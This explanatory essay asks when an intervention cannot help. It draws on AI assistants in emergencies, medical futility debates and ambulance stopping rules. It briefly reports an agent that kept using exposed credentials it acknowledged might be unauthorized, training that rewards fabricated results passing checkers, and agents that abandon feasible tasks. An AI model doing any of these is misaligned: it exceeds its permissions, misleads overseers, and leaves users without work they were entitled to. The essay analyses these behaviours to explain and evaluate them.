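# Training AI assistants to recognize when their intervention cannot help

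## What does it mean that an intervention cannot help?

People now bring emergencies to AI assistants, such as a relative who has collapsed, thoughts of suicide, or a company database that has stopped working. An intervention is anything the assistant says or does to change how the emergency turns out. Some interventions have no chance, or almost none, of helping. An assistant that cannot recognize them may waste time, get in the way of people who could help, or report a success that never happened. It can also give up on someone it could have helped.

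Suppose a man's heart has stopped and an ambulance crew is already doing chest compressions. His daughter asks an AI assistant on her phone what she should do.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) report another exchange in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user told the chatbot Claude Opus 5 that they might want to die by suicide, and the chatbot replied with crisis line numbers. The user declined, preferring to keep talking to the chatbot. In its next reply, the chatbot promised to stay ("I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere") and asked whether the user was safe, but did not recommend outside help.

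*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a third case, involving a software agent, which is an assistant that takes actions through software tools over many steps. The agent's job is to recover eleven records, but only five ever existed in the system.

In each case the assistant could carry on. Whether it should depends first of all on whether carrying on would change the outcome.

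### The effect of acting

Write q1 for the chance of a good outcome if the assistant acts, and q0 for the chance if it does not. The effect of acting is the difference between them:

effect of acting = q1 − q0

An intervention cannot help when this difference is about zero or less. A low q1 alone does not show that an intervention cannot help. A patient with a 10% chance of survival if somebody acts and a 2% chance otherwise will probably die either way, but acting makes his survival five times as likely.

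A large health programme shows how far the difference can part company with the prospects. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) covers a nationwide scheme in which people monitor their blood pressure at home. The researchers matched participants with similar patients outside the scheme. After six months 74.2% of participants had their blood pressure under control, against 69.0% of the others, an effect of 5.2 percentage points. Among patients whose pressure was uncontrolled at the start, the figures were 62.6% and 50.4%, an effect of 12.2 points. Anyone who looked only at q1 would offer the scheme to the patients with the best prospects, when it apparently did more than twice as much for the patients with worse ones. (Matching cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded, so these are estimates.)

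Acting is **futile** when q1 and q0 are both low, so that the outcome will be bad either way. The agent's chance of recovering eleven records is 0 whether it works all night or stops now. In medicine, the chance is seldom exactly zero. *Addressing 'futility' in psychiatry* (Kious, Levitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with obsessive–compulsive disorder who did not respond to extended-release fluvoxamine. The immediate-release form is unlikely to help, though few would call it impossible. How low the chance must be before a doctor may call a treatment futile is disputed.

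Acting is **redundant** when q1 and q0 are both high, because the good outcome is likely anyway. For decades, hospitals gave oxygen liberally to heart attack patients, and staff strongly believed it helped (Hofmann, Abebe and colleagues, *Routine Oxygen Therapy Does Not Improve Health-Related Quality of Life*, 2021). Hofmann, James and colleagues tested the practice on 6,629 Swedish patients whose blood oxygen was not low (*Oxygen therapy in suspected acute myocardial infarction*, 2017). They randomly assigned about half to receive oxygen through a mask for 6 to 12 hours and left the rest on ordinary air. A year later, 95.0% of the oxygen group and 94.9% of the others were alive.

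Acting is **harmful** when q1 is lower than q0. In psychological debriefing, a counsellor encourages a survivor to go back over a traumatic event soon after it happens. Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, debriefed a randomly chosen group of burn patients and gave a control group no intervention. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 9% of the controls. If freedom from PTSD is the good outcome, q1 is 74%, q0 is 91% and the effect is minus 17 points. This probably overstates the harm, because the debriefed group happened to start with worse burns and higher scores on the initial questionnaires, both of which are associated with poorer recovery.

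Still, later evidence offers little support for debriefing. Across the 15 trials in Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, most of poor quality, a single session did no better than control at preventing PTSD, and one trial found a significantly higher risk at one year. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests an explanation: most survivors never develop the disorder, and going over the trauma again may interfere with a recovery already under way.

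Marketing analysts use much the same split. Their method, uplift modelling, predicts how much a decision changes each person's behaviour. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) lists the four standard types: "lost causes", who will not buy whatever happens; "sure things", who will buy anyway; "do-not-disturbs", who will buy unless contacted; and "persuadables", who will buy only if contacted.

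The types bring out something that an average hides. If everyone gets the intervention, the buyers are the sure things and the persuadables. If nobody does, the buyers are the sure things and the do-not-disturbs. Subtract, and the sure things cancel:

q1 − q0 = share of persuadables − share of do-not-disturbs

An average effect of zero may mean that the intervention changes nobody's outcome, or that it helps one person in ten and harms another one in ten. We can't directly observe whether it helps, harms or doesn't affect a particular person, because we see that person's outcome either with the intervention or without it, but not both.

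q0 also depends on assumptions about what others will do, because it is rarely the chance of a good outcome if everybody did nothing. In the Swedish trial, doctors could still give oxygen to a patient on ordinary air whose oxygen level fell, and 7% of the patients on air in the group that Hofmann, Abebe and colleagues followed up came to need it. The trial therefore compared oxygen for everyone with oxygen for those who turned out to need it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) addresses the general problem. On the most widely accepted definition, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and the paper recommends measuring that against a stated default action or policy, which need not be inaction. For an assistant, a sensible default is whatever the people and systems around it will do if it does not intervene.

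The man on the kitchen floor is an awkward case. Suppose his chance of survival is 20% with the crew at work, and still 20% if the assistant also explains chest compressions to his daughter. His chances are neither hopeless nor good, and the assistant can't change them. "Redundant" is the closest word for its instructions, since the crew already supplies everything they could. Ten minutes earlier, with only the daughter in the room, the same instructions might have helped a great deal. The effect of an intervention therefore depends partly on when it happens. The participants in the workshop behind Kious and colleagues' statement agreed unanimously that the same is true in medicine, where a treatment that is futile now may not be futile later.

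### Unable, not permitted, or unsure

An assistant may have to stop because it lacks the means to do a task, which has little to do with futility. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) creates test cases of this kind automatically by taking a task that an agent can finish and removing a tool the task depends on. The task is then infeasible, meaning that the agent cannot complete it with the tools, information and permissions it has, though a colleague with the missing tool still could. The user needs to know whether the agent lacks a tool or the task is impossible for anyone, such as recovering a record that never existed, because only a missing tool gives a reason to ask someone else.

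An agent's failure is weak evidence that its intervention cannot help. Chen and colleagues distinguish whether a task is feasible from whether a particular agent completes it. An agent can take the right approach to a feasible task and still fail to carry it out.

An assistant may also have the means to help but no right to use them. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed login credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued. In such a case, q1 may be high, but the agent should still stop.

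Not knowing whether an intervention will help is different from judging that it will almost certainly change nothing, even if an assistant's best estimate of the benefit is zero in both cases. Reaching the second judgment can take a lot of evidence. After 6,629 patients, the margin of error in the oxygen trial still ran from a risk of death about a fifth lower with oxygen to one about a fifth higher. An assistant with one conversation to go on will usually know much less. It does not need to be certain before it stops, since most of the participants whose views Kious and colleagues report asked only for reasonable confidence that a treatment's burdens outweigh its benefits. But an assistant that is unsure should say so, and should look for more information if there is time.

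The case of the suicidal user belongs here, at least for now, because nobody has shown that recommending the crisis line a second or a fifth time is futile. Nepal and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet tested which forms of continued engagement best lead people to seek help.

### Acting, handing off and standing down

The assistant can act, hand off, or stand down. Handing off means passing the matter to a person or service able to act and checking, where possible, that they have it. Standing down means no longer trying to change the outcome and saying so plainly. To choose among these, the assistant has to judge how bad each mistake would be as well as estimate the effect of intervening.

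A hand-off is more than a referral because someone else has to take over. Nepal and colleagues define a referral as any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, or to be near another person. The list of crisis lines in their exchange was a referral, but the user turned it down, so nobody had taken over and the user was in as much danger as before.

Standing down always means standing down from a particular goal. q1 and q0 are the chances of a good outcome, and somebody has to decide which outcome counts as good. According to *Medical futility and its challenges*, disputes between families and medical teams are about what the goal is and who has the right to set it. The effect of acting changes with the goal, since a drug that cannot cure a patient may be very good at relieving his pain.

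Kious and colleagues hold that people whose illness cannot be remedied should still receive care intended to relieve their suffering. The definitions of futility they review apply to specific treatments, and a psychiatrist who judges one futile should stress what else is available and repeatedly affirm a commitment to the patient. The participants also mostly agreed that a patient who calls treatment hopeless may be testing whether the psychiatrist will stay, or asking indirectly for reassurance, and that quickly agreeing with the patient could then be disastrous. This warning applies directly to chatbots.

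The same holds for the three opening cases. The assistant cannot help with the compressions, but it can keep the daughter company and help her list her father's medicines for the crew. A chatbot that stops urging the user to call the crisis line can keep asking whether they are safe. The agent can deliver the five records it found and report that the other six never existed. Chen and colleagues test for this kind of reporting. On a blocked task, an agent earns full credit under their strict score only if it identifies the obstacle, invents no result, formally abandons the task and gives the correct reason.

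### Two errors, and calibration

A missed intervention is a failure to act when acting would have helped, and a needless intervention is an action that could not help. An assistant can avoid all missed interventions by always acting, or all needless ones by never acting, so Chen and colleagues build their tests by pairing each solvable task with altered versions that nobody could properly complete. The solvable task shows whether the assistant refuses needlessly, and the altered versions show whether it persists when it cannot succeed.

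Outside a test, needless interventions are much easier to spot than missed ones, because they leave a bill, a side effect or a long log of failed commands. A missed intervention often looks just like a hopeless case. The patient dies or the job stays undone, and nobody finds out what one more attempt would have achieved.

To keep both errors down, an assistant needs to give probabilities that people can trust. It is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose an agent estimates on 100 occasions that another attempt has a 5% chance of fixing a failed job. If about five of the attempts work, the agent is well calibrated. If 30 work, it is much too pessimistic, and an operator who believed it would have abandoned 30 jobs that one more try would have finished.

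That check is easy because a broken job rarely repairs itself, so q0 is close to zero and the success rate roughly equals the effect. Patients do recover by themselves, so the check needs a comparison group in medicine. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* sorts patients by the size of the effect that its model predicts, then compares those who had home monitoring with those who did not within each group. This method needs both kinds of patients, and an assistant that stands down every time it predicts failure produces no cases of intervention that could prove the prediction wrong.

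Accurate probability estimates do not guarantee good decisions. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of an agent on simulated customer-service tasks. The versions shared a model and differed only in their harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). Their stated beliefs about which tasks were feasible were about equally accurate. Yet on 32 feasible tasks not used to choose the harnesses, one version solved 59%, while the other, selected solely for how well it abandoned impossible tasks, solved 28%. These figures are rough because each version attempted each task only once, but the gap is wide.

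### Training by example and by reward

An assistant's readiness to persist or stop comes largely from its training. A language model first learns to predict text, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Developers then adjust the weights in two main ways. In training by example, they show the model requests paired with good responses, which makes similar responses more likely. In training by reward, a person, another model or an automatic check scores the model's own attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

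Reward can teach behaviour that nobody specified, including behaviour nobody wanted. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. On an impossible task, an agent that makes up a result and gets it past the checker one time in twenty earns 0.05 points on average. An agent that reports the obstacle earns nothing, so training favours the made-up result. If every report of impossibility instead earned 1 point, the agent would do best by declaring all its tasks impossible, including those it could have finished.

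Cheng and colleagues find that current evaluations of agents mainly reward persistence and completed tasks. A better scheme rewards agents for finishing feasible tasks and for stopping on infeasible ones, but it requires developers to know in advance which tasks are which. They can know this for a task with missing records, because they build the task themselves, but not for a conversation with a suicidal user.

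## When is a medical treatment futile, and who decides?

Doctors have argued for decades about how to tell in advance that a treatment cannot help. *Medical Futility* (Jecker, 2007) describes one of their hardest cases, that of Helga Wanglie. Mrs Wanglie was 85 when respiratory failure put her on a ventilator, a machine that breathes for the patient. She stayed awake and could communicate, but months of attempts to wean her off the ventilator failed. During a further attempt her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but she did not wake up, and they later diagnosed a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has no awareness of herself or her surroundings. They suggested stopping the ventilator because it was doing her no good. Her husband, daughter and son insisted that it continue.

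### Five definitions and one patient

Under the narrowest definition, a treatment is futile only if it cannot have its intended effect on the body, like an antibiotic given for bacteria known to resist it. In 1992, Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader presented this physiological futility as the version free of value judgments. Mrs Wanglie's ventilator moved air in and out of her lungs, so it was not futile by this standard.

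In 1990, Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen went further, proposing to call a treatment quantitatively futile if it had been useless in the last 100 cases, counting a doctor's own cases, colleagues' cases and published reports. Whether Mrs Wanglie's ventilator meets this definition depends on what counts as useful. A ventilator would keep nearly all patients like her breathing but would probably return none to consciousness.

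The same paper called a treatment qualitatively futile if it merely preserves permanent unconsciousness or fails to end a patient's total dependence on intensive care. Mrs Wanglie's ventilator is the standard example. The intensive care criterion is more contentious because it covers patients who are awake and may want to go on living.

Brody and Halevy (1995), in *Is Futility a Futile Concept*, also distinguish two kinds of futility that depend on how long the patient has left to live. In imminent-demise futility, the patient will die very soon whatever the treatment does, often before leaving hospital. In lethal-condition futility, the patient has a disease that will kill them within weeks or months and that the treatment does not affect. Restarting the heart of someone dying of liver failure is an example. Mrs Wanglie's case fits neither definition well, since a ventilator can keep an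 unconscious patient alive for a long time.

Brody and Halevy set five tests for any definition of futility: it must be precise, be usable in advance, be acceptable to society, cover a significant number of cases, and not depend on the patient or family agreeing. They concluded that no existing proposal was adequate. It is hard to meet the tests for social acceptance and coverage together. Almost everyone accepts that doctors may refuse a treatment with no physical effect, but requests for such treatment are rare, and the definitions that cover more common disputes are contested.

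### What a hundred failures can show

The 100-case rule can at least be checked with arithmetic. Suppose a treatment has a true success rate p, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that all 100 cases fail is (1 − p)^100. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

After a treatment fails 100 times in a row, a doctor can rule out success rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, because a treatment that works 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time. The doctor cannot rule out lower rates with the same confidence. A treatment that works 1% of the time would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time.

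Jecker states the threshold as a chance of benefit below 1 in 100, but 100 failures in a row do not establish that the chance is that low. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 consecutive failures. If a hospital stopped offering a treatment whose true success rate was 3%, about 30 of the next 1,000 patients would have benefited from it but would not receive it.

A Bayesian calculation gives the rule more support. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, then after 100 failures the next patient's chance of success is 1 in 102, just under 1%. This is a best guess, though, and the true rate may be higher.

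The rule also assumes that the 100 earlier patients resemble the next one. Jecker describes a 30-year-old woman with leukaemia whose chemotherapy had failed and whose pneumonia was not responding to treatment. Staff asked whether she wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stopped. She and her family said yes, but the staff objected. A study of 294 patients who received CPR at a Boston hospital supported their objection, since none of the patients with pneumonia, sepsis, acute stroke or metastatic cancer lived to go home.

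However, each of those groups had fewer than 294 patients. If 50 of the patients had pneumonia and none survived, that would still be compatible with a survival rate of up to 5.8%. Narrowing the group to young adults with leukaemia would make it more like the woman in question but leave even fewer cases. Deaths are also weaker evidence that treatment is futile when doctors stopped treatment early because they expected the patients to die.

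Doctors often have no count of similar past cases. Ryan Nguyen was born six weeks early with kidney failure, a bowel obstruction and brain damage. His doctors in Spokane, Washington, judged further life support futile. He would need about two years of dialysis and then a kidney transplant, and most of the specialists they consulted thought this virtually impossible. A doctor in Portland read about the case and took Ryan as a patient. Ryan came off the ventilator, had bowel surgery and then came off dialysis, with his kidneys working at about three-quarters of normal capacity.

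Jecker replies that a rare success does not make a treatment worthwhile for the great majority of such babies. One survivor cannot disprove a claim about odds, but this claim rested on specialists' experience, which is hard to check, and they had assessed a course of treatment that Ryan turned out not to need.

### Where the values come in

Even with perfect statistics, somebody has to decide that a 1% chance of success is too low and 5% is not. Truog, Brett and Frader rejected the whole concept of futility on these grounds. *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, a set of letters responding to them by Solomon, Lewis and colleagues, quotes their complaint that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled". A doctor who calls a treatment futile seems to be reporting a fact, so the family may not realize there is anything to discuss.

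The American Medical Association's ethics council (CEJA) came to accept much of this. Its *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* (1996) states that the meaning of futility "inherently involves a value judgment". The association's *Medically ineffective interventions* (2022) holds that no single, universal definition is possible.

People disagree on how low the chance of success must be for a treatment to count as futile. In the Japanese survey reported in *Can physicians’ judgments of futility be accepted by patients*, 41% of doctors and 34% of laypeople named no threshold, while 17.9% of doctors and 27.0% of laypeople chose 1% or less. In trauma care, *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* (2026) gives a 90% or 95% likelihood of death as example thresholds. Treating a patient with a 5% chance of survival could then count as futile, even though that chance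 is five times Jecker's threshold.

Jecker denies that her line is arbitrary. She argues that an outcome seen in 1 case in 100 or fewer in a clinical trial could be chance, so a treatment with that record offers no significant benefit. This confuses the significance level with the share of patients whom the treatment saves. A significance level concerns how often a result at least as strong would turn up if the treatment did nothing. If 10 of 1,000 treated patients survived and none of 1,000 similar untreated patients did, the result would be statistically significant by the usual standards, even though the treatment worked only 1% of the time.

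Her better argument concerns the cost of trying. If a hospital routinely gives a painful treatment that helps 1 patient in 100, the other 99 suffer for nothing. But then the threshold ought to depend on how much they suffer. The workshop that Kious and colleagues report took this view, agreeing that a treatment is qualitatively futile if and only if its expected burdens exceed its expected benefits. Let p be the chance that the treatment makes the difference, b the value of success, and c the burden, which the patient bears either way. The treatment is worth trying when:

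p × b > c, or p > c/b

By this formula, a patient who values survival at 1,000 times the burden of CPR should accept CPR for a 1 in 500 chance of survival, while one who values survival at 20 times the burden should refuse it even for a 1 in 50 chance. The formula removes the need for a universal threshold, but someone still has to choose the values of b and c. Most of the workshop's participants thought these should come mainly from the patient.

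Relying on physiological futility avoids these questions, but a treatment can have its intended effect on the body without helping the patient. Jecker (2023), in *Medical Futility and Physician Assisted Death*, gives the example of early nineteenth-century drugs that reliably made patients vomit or sweat, as intended, but did them no good. She concludes that medicine has goals of its own, such as curing disease, relieving pain and preventing premature death, and that doctors need not provide treatments that do not serve those goals.

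Robert Veatch and Carol Mason Spicer, quoted in the Catholic Health Association's journal Health Progress, draw the same line between effect and benefit but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that medical science cannot establish whether an effect is a benefit, so clinicians' judgment cannot settle the question. Their argument is the stronger one in Mrs Wanglie's case, because nobody disagreed about what the ventilator did. Her husband believed that life should be maintained as long as possible in any circumstances, and no test result could have shown him to be wrong.

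### "Potentially inappropriate"

In 2015 five intensive care societies, in a statement led by Gabriel Bosslet, tried to keep the word "futile" useful by applying it to fewer treatments. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* summarizes their scheme. A treatment is futile only if it has no possibility of achieving its physiological goal, and doctors should never give it. A treatment that might achieve that goal but is ethically questionable is "potentially inappropriate". Doctors then have to deliberate with the family about the patient's values, the odds, and what condition the patient would find acceptable. "Potentially" means that the doctors' view is provisional until others have reviewed it.

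Mrs Wanglie's ventilator would fall into this class. Her doctors could still have argued for stopping it, but they would have had to present that as an opinion about what was worthwhile.

Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen object in *The abuse of futility* that "inappropriate" is a vague and even misleading word in intensive care. In ordinary speech it covers so much, including jokes, that it trivializes a decision about life and death. They add that a concept should not be dropped just because it has no universally accepted definition, since people also disagree about the definition of death and the right to abortion.

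The complaint about the word is fair, but the comparison with death helps their case less than they suppose. American states settled the legal definition of death largely through legislation and the courts, rather than leaving each doctor to choose one.

### Who gets the last word

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ways of settling disputes over futility. One is to let the patient decide, or a surrogate if the patient cannot. A treatment is then futile only if it fails by the patient's own standards. The court in the Wanglie case took roughly this course and left the decision with the patient's husband. But a surrogate may not know what the patient would want. Mrs Wanglie left no record of her wishes, and research cited in the paper finds that surrogates misjudge patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases.

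Another approach respects the patient's wishes within reasonable limits. Doctors may refuse to prescribe antibiotics for a virus, or to give a treatment that is very likely to do serious harm and has only a tiny chance of success. Kious and colleagues report two harder cases. A patient who would rather be alert than free of hallucinations has an understandable reason to refuse a sedating drug. Another patient refuses antipsychotics because he doesn't want to enrich companies that he believes conspired to implant devices in his body. Some participants would have disregarded the second patient's goal when judging futility. Others warned that a goal often looks unreasonable only because few people share it. Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu suggest surveying the public about which requests are reasonable, though the results can also reflect the majority's prejudice.

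Hospitals often use a procedure instead. The American Medical Association recommends a series of discussions and, if those fail, referral to an ethics committee, then transfer to another institution, and finally an end to treatment. The 2015 statement also sets out steps, and *Futility Recast*, an article in the bioethics journal *Dignitas*, notes that those steps can end with doctors overriding the surrogate. Critics say a committee often just moves the decision from one group of doctors to another, without outside review or stated criteria.

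Who should sit on the committee depends on what the disagreement is about. More doctors can help establish whether an antibiotic will clear an unconscious patient's pneumonia, but doctors have no special authority on whether it is worth clearing.

Texas put such a procedure into law in 1999. If a doctor refuses to continue life-sustaining treatment that a patient's family wants, an ethics committee reviews the case. If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must help look for another provider, and it may stop treatment after a waiting period. A 2023 amendment extended the family's notice of the committee meeting from 48 hours to seven days and the waiting period from 10 days to 25. It also barred committees from considering a disability the patient had before admission, unless the disability is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate. *Futility, the multiorganization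 policy statement, and the Schneiderman response* recommends that other states develop similar processes.

According to Prince and colleagues, doctors in Canada may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority. The rule is clearest in Ontario, where the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2013 that doctors needed consent to take Hassan Rasouli off life support. Ontario doctors who think a family is wrong to refuse consent can apply to an independent tribunal, which decides based on the patient's known wishes or, if none are known, the patient's best interests.

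Both systems keep the patient alive during a dispute. If nobody takes a further step, the hospital may stop treatment in Texas, while treatment continues in Ontario. The Texas system therefore carries more risk of stopping treatment that could help, and Ontario's carries more risk of continuing treatment that can't. Transfer offers a partial check, as it did for Ryan Nguyen, because a second hospital's willingness to treat shows that competent doctors disagree. A refusal is weaker evidence that they agree, since the hospital may simply lack beds or money.

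### Futility is not rationing

A hospital is rationing when it withholds a treatment that would help a patient, because the money, bed or blood would do more good elsewhere. Suppose one intensive care bed is free, and it would raise one patient's chance of survival from 2% to 10% and another's from 30% to 70%. Giving it to the second patient may well be right, since it adds 40 percentage points instead of 8, but it would still be false to tell the first patient's family that intensive care would be futile.

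Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when its real drawback is its cost. The family then believes that nothing can be done and has no reason to look for another hospital or to question how the first one spends its money. Kious and colleagues describe a workshop where many participants thought that costs to society had no place in decisions about an individual, but some held that cost or scarcity could make a treatment futile.

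*Expensive care* (2018) discusses using explicit resource-based thresholds to decide which intensive care treatments are potentially inappropriate. Patients and voters can at least challenge a cost limit that is stated openly. A software agent that stops because it has used up its budget can be just as open about why it stopped.

### What AI could contribute

Prince and colleagues also ask what AI could add under each approach to futility. Their review is largely theoretical, and they do not test any system in a real dispute.

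Under a quantitative definition of futility, AI could help by estimating a treatment's odds of success more accurately. Some models predict deaths among critically ill patients on ventilators at 30 days, 90 days and one year, and others may be able to predict whether a defibrillator will succeed after a cardiac arrest. Where professionals have already agreed on a threshold for futility, accurate predictions would help them apply it consistently, but predictions cannot determine what the threshold should be. For most treatments, professionals would also need a forecast of how the patient would fare untreated.

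When futility depends on the patient's goals, AI might help identify those goals. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a still-hypothetical "personalized patient preference predictor", trained on information about a patient or produced by the patient, for use once that person can no longer decide. For Mrs Wanglie, it would have had to infer her wishes from whatever other information she had left. A difficulty that surrogates face would also apply to the predictor, since about 30% of patients' preferences about the end of life change over time. Prince and colleagues want such predictions to inform decisions without settling them.

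For rationing, they knew of no model that predicts both cost and effectiveness. One method they describe ranks patients by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiplies the two ranks. This method uses the likelihood of success (q1) where it should use the effect of treatment, and ranking discards the size of the differences between patients. People still have to decide what counts as a fair distribution.

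The most practical use of AI may be the least ambitious one, which is to set out where the family and the doctors agree, where they differ, and which of their beliefs are factually wrong. That would show whether they disagree about the treatment's chance of success or about its goal. AI could also compare a request with local survey results to judge whether it is reasonable, though people would still have to decide what counts as reasonable.

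Prince and colleagues also see ways AI could make disputes worse. Its forecast may become a third opinion to argue over. A model whose forecasts cannot be explained is poorly suited to a dispute in which the family already suspects it has not heard the real reason. And a model that learns from deaths following its own verdicts may become more confident without justification. They conclude that doctors or courts must keep final responsibility, and that a system should be at least as accurate as the people it assists before anyone uses it. They do not consider accuracy sufficient, since patients may prefer a relative's judgment even when they know it is less accurate.

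### Futile for which goal, and whose?

An assistant asked whether something is worth trying faces the same question as Mrs Wanglie's doctors. CPR had almost no chance of getting the woman with leukaemia home. If she had wanted only to live until a daughter arrived from another state, a single day might have been enough. Jecker accepts temporary exceptions of this kind. More than half of the doctors interviewed at three Brisbane hospitals for *What does “futility” mean* (White, Willmott and colleagues, 2016) went further, describing treatment that they considered futile but justified, such as short-term treatment that supports the patient's family.

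The person asking an AI assistant about treatment is often not the patient. A son who asks whether his mother should stay on a ventilator may be describing his own hopes, which the assistant cannot assume she shares. It can explain what the ventilator is likely to achieve and ask what she said she would want. If it tells him only that further treatment is futile, it has chosen the goal of treatment for her without telling him what that goal is.

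## How reliable are rules for stopping treatment?

Ambulance crews don't have time to consult an ethics committee when deciding whether to keep trying to restart a patient's heart. Many use a termination-of-resuscitation rule, a short checklist for deciding when to stop. These are the best-tested explicit rules for stopping an intervention, because researchers can compare the checklist's results with what happened to thousands of patients.

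### The basic life support rule

Under the basic life support rule, a crew may stop if they did not witness the arrest, nobody has given the patient an electric shock, and the patient's circulation has not returned.

Suppose the man whose daughter was asking an assistant for help had collapsed in front of her eight minutes before the ambulance arrived. The crew did not see his heart stop, so he meets the first condition, even though his daughter saw it. They attach a defibrillator, which checks for a heart rhythm that a shock might correct. It finds no electrical activity and advises against a shock, so he meets the second condition. The crew continue CPR, but his pulse does not return. He now meets all three conditions, and the crew may stop. If they had given even one shock, or if his pulse had returned, they would have taken him to hospital.

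The details vary from place to place. In Detroit, crews who cannot restore a pulse continue CPR for 30 minutes before consulting a doctor remotely, and only the doctor can authorize them to stop.

To find out how often the rule is wrong, researchers need patients who met it but were treated anyway. Japan has many, because its crews may not stop treatment at the scene unless there are definitive signs of death, such as rigor mortis. In *Reevaluating basic life support termination criteria using post-arrival data*, Suekane, Takayama and Morishita (2026) analysed the records of 59,114 adults taken to Japanese emergency hospitals. The rule would have allowed crews to stop treating 43,737 of them. Thirty days later, 408 (0.93%) of those patients were alive, and 53 (0.12%) had a favourable neurological outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst. Among the 15,377 patients who did not meet the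 rule, 20.5% survived.

A patient whose crew stops treatment will almost certainly die, so q0 is close to zero and 0.93% is roughly the effect of continuing. That is just under Jecker's 1-in-100 threshold for futility. The true effect may be somewhat larger, since hospital doctors could also give up early on patients who looked hopeless.

The rule would have picked out 408 of the 3,567 surviving patients for stopping treatment, or about one in nine. Of the 1,833 patients with a favourable neurological outcome, it would have picked out one in 35. Which figure matters more depends on whether the goal is survival or survival without severe brain damage.

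### How a small error becomes lost lives

Suppose 10,000 patients like those in Japan meet the rule, and crews stop treatment every time. The expected number of lost survivors is:

10,000 × 408 / 43,737 ≈ 93

About 12 of the 93 would have had a favourable neurological outcome. The other 9,907 patients would have died within 30 days anyway, and for them the rule avoids a trip to hospital and a resuscitation attempt there.

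The number of lost survivors also depends on how many patients survive in the first place. In the Japanese data, the rule picked out 11.4% of survivors and 78% of those who died. Let s be the share of all patients who would survive with full treatment. Among patients who meet the rule, the share who would survive is then:

0.114s / (0.114s + 0.78(1 − s))

This gives the 93 lost survivors per 10,000 when s is 6%, as in Japan, and 196 when s is 12%. The checklist tells the two groups apart just as well, but it misses more survivors because there are more of them. An ambulance service that gets better at saving people therefore needs to recheck its stopping rule.

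Suekane and colleagues tried to reduce the error by adding a blood test on arrival at hospital. Among patients who met the rule and had a potassium level above 7.0 milliequivalents per litre, 27 of 12,800 survived, or 21 per 10,000. The paper rounds the share who died to 1.00. The stricter rule covers fewer than a third of the patients who met the original one, and it cannot prevent unnecessary journeys to hospital because the test is done after arrival. Its accuracy needs checking on new patients, since the researchers chose and assessed the potassium thresholds using the same registry.

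### What happened when Detroit adopted the rule

Detroit officially adopted the basic life support rule in June 2018. *Validation of the Termination of Resuscitation Rules in Detroit* (Husain, Chalek and colleagues, 2025) compared 656 cardiac arrests before that date with 650 after it.

| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who met the rule | 444 | 453 |
| Share of them taken to hospital | 77% | 34% |
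| Survivors among them | 13 (2.9%) | 4 (0.9%) |
| Survival among patients who did not meet the rule | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| Survival among all patients | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The rule's conditions did not change after adoption, but it appeared to become more accurate because the share of patients who met it and died rose from 97.1% to 99.1%. Crews were now taking far fewer of these patients to hospital, which removed most of the cases that could have shown the rule to be wrong.

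Husain and colleagues conclude that adoption reduced transport without affecting survival, because the overall survival rate hardly changed. But their figures are also consistent with adoption having reduced survival among patients who met the rule. If those patients had survived at the earlier rate, about 13 would have lived instead of four. Better survival among the other patients could have hidden that loss in the overall rate. The numbers are too small to show which interpretation is right, and other things may have changed between the two periods.

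The researchers also tested a stricter version, which applied only if the crew took more than 7 minutes 27 seconds to reach the patient. None of the 148 patients who met it survived. By the same arithmetic as for 100 failed treatments, 148 deaths in a row are still compatible with a survival rate of about 2%.

### Why England chose a guideline instead

Smyth, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a national consensus guideline for termination of resuscitation*, set out to update guidance that English ambulance services had used for more than 20 years without formal evaluation. They reviewed 43 observational studies from 11 countries and found no randomized trials. Only one study had tested a rule in actual use. They rated the evidence as very low certainty and judged the rules unlikely to suit the UK.

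One reason was that most of the studies came from places where very few patients survive, whereas 7.8% of patients in England were alive after 30 days. When the team modelled the rules at survival rates of 8%, 10% and 12%, the number of missed survivors rose substantially.

The researchers then tested 29 rules on English registry data. Four correctly identified 99% of survivors, but they recommended stopping in fewer than 10% of cases, so they would rarely have helped a crew decide. Three others recommended stopping for roughly half of the patients who survived. The test covered only patients who reached hospital with CPR still in progress. Crews had already decided that these patients were worth transporting, so the rules might perform differently across all cardiac arrests.

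The team instead wrote a consensus guideline with ambulance services, doctors, patient representatives and others. It sets out factors for clinicians to weigh and lets them stop treatment regardless of the heart's rhythm. They should then wait five minutes before formally recognizing death. National roll-out was still pending when the paper appeared in June 2026.

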